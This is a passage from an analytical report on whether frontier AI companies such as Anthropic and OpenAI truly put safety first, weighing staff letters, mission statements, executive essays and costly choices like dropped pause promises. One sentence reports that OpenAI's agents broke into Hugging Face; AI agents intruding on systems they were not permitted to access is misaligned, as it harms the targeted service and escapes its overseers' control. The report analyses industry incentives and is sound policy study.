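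The statement identifies a real tension, but racing while warning against the race doesn't show what a company wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a company that would much prefer a joint pause races when the others do. The critics have a stronger argument about trust. If a company has revised one promise when keeping it was about to become difficult, its rivals have reason to discount the next, whatever the company's motives were.

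### What staff can change

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in a public letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask their employers to slow down alone, which fits the view that a pause needs reciprocity. People at competing companies signed the same text, which is also evidence of a shared professional norm.

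It is less clear how widely staff share the norm. The signatories were self-selected and came from several companies, and Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees that September. The letter may have influenced executives, since Amodei used its title in his call for a slowdown six weeks later. But he may already have agreed with it, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the same month, which gave both staff and executives a reason to worry.

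Staff who move between companies can also change those companies' priorities. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Moves like his may lead the new company to care more about safety and the old one to care less, which can widen the difference between two rivals even if no individual's values change. Former colleagues at both companies may make it easier to arrange a joint test, but they can't help much if the people who would have argued for it inside one company have left.

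Once employees can sell their shares, they can afford to resign over safety, which makes a threat to leave more credible. But those who stay and keep their shares lose money if a delay lowers the price. Anthropic has also created voting shares for employees, which Mowshowitz says it allocates almost entirely according to how much stock each has pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who have committed to giving their wealth away, though the biggest donors are likely to be early employees who already share the founders' outlook.

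No published survey seems to measure how people at frontier developers rank safety against sales or speed. Researchers could ask staff confidentially how many weeks of delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, with and without a matching delay by rivals. The gap between the two answers would show how much their willingness to delay depends on rivals doing the same. Repeating the survey and following people who changed employers would help to show whether a change in a company's results came from staff changing their minds or from turnover.

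### Missions and essays

Without such surveys, outsiders rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's share prospectus, where the company also warns that it can't assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Boston 25 News notes that the words weren't legally binding.

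A mission statement is weak evidence that a company puts safety first, because an insincere company would publish one too, to attract recruits and reassure customers and officials. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company does or doesn't put safety first, and that 95 per cent of companies that do and 80 per cent of those that don't would publish such a statement. Reading it should raise her estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent. If 30 per cent of companies that put safety first and 3 per cent of those that don't would accept a long delay that rivals didn't match, seeing such a delay should raise her estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

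Professed missions may still influence what companies want. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each writer says he is not a prophet but makes prophecies, presents AGI as the next step in history, admits risks within an optimistic story, and implies that his company is indispensable without describing it as a business.

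Barkett accepts that the essays can be read as advertising to investors and regulators, but he thinks this reading is incomplete because it takes the companies' interests as given. He argues that an executive who writes as a steward of humanity's future helps to create that role and the interests that go with it. Wendt makes a similar argument about roles.

Barkett's evidence supports the claim about rhetoric better than the claim about interests. A close reading of two texts can't show how readers responded or whether either executive later made different decisions. He also allows that imitation and shared market pressures may partly explain the similarities. If he is right about the role, however, it could make cooperation harder, because a company that thinks itself indispensable will see a rival's lead as a danger to humanity and a pause as a failure of duty. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI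 expressed the opposite idea, that someone else's success could fulfil its mission.

### Looking for costly choices

The four signs introduced at the start of the report (endurance when burdens grow, burdens accepted without reciprocity, private reasons that match public ones, and the response to new information) concern conduct instead. Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons pass a modest test of endurance, because the company introduced them in May 2025 and kept them when it rewrote its policy, though it described their cost as reasonable. It dropped its promise to pause before that promise had prevented a release. This pattern fits a company that values safety up to some limit, but it can't show whether that limit has changed since 2023.

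Anthropic has also accepted some costs that rivals didn't have to match. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and The Straits Times quotes its claim that it passed up image and video generation to direct computing power towards research and safety. Both decisions probably cost it revenue, but they may also have served its interests. A model that helped criminals could have brought lawsuits and regulation, and a smaller company may do better by concentrating on a few products. The restriction on Mythos Preview is the stronger evidence, because Anthropic had already paid to build the model.

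Outsiders have the least evidence about private reasons. The conversations the LessWrong critic recalled suggest that some Anthropic staff spoke about the pause in private much as the company did in public, but they were talking to someone whose trust they wanted, and they weren't the people who later decided to drop the pause. For OpenAI, the reversal of Altman's dismissal shows what staff and investors would fight for, but it is little evidence of how the current directors discuss safety.

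The most useful test of Anthropic's explanation is how it responds to new information. If it dropped its promise because it didn't expect its rivals to reciprocate, it should bind itself again as reciprocity becomes more likely. In September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's call to slow down. Yet Mowshowitz reads the October share filing as committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators on its own, but to do the rest only if the whole industry does. That is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, since its rivals had offered support but had not bound themselves. If they do, and outsiders can verify that they comply, Anthropic will no longer be able to cite their conduct as a reason to continue.
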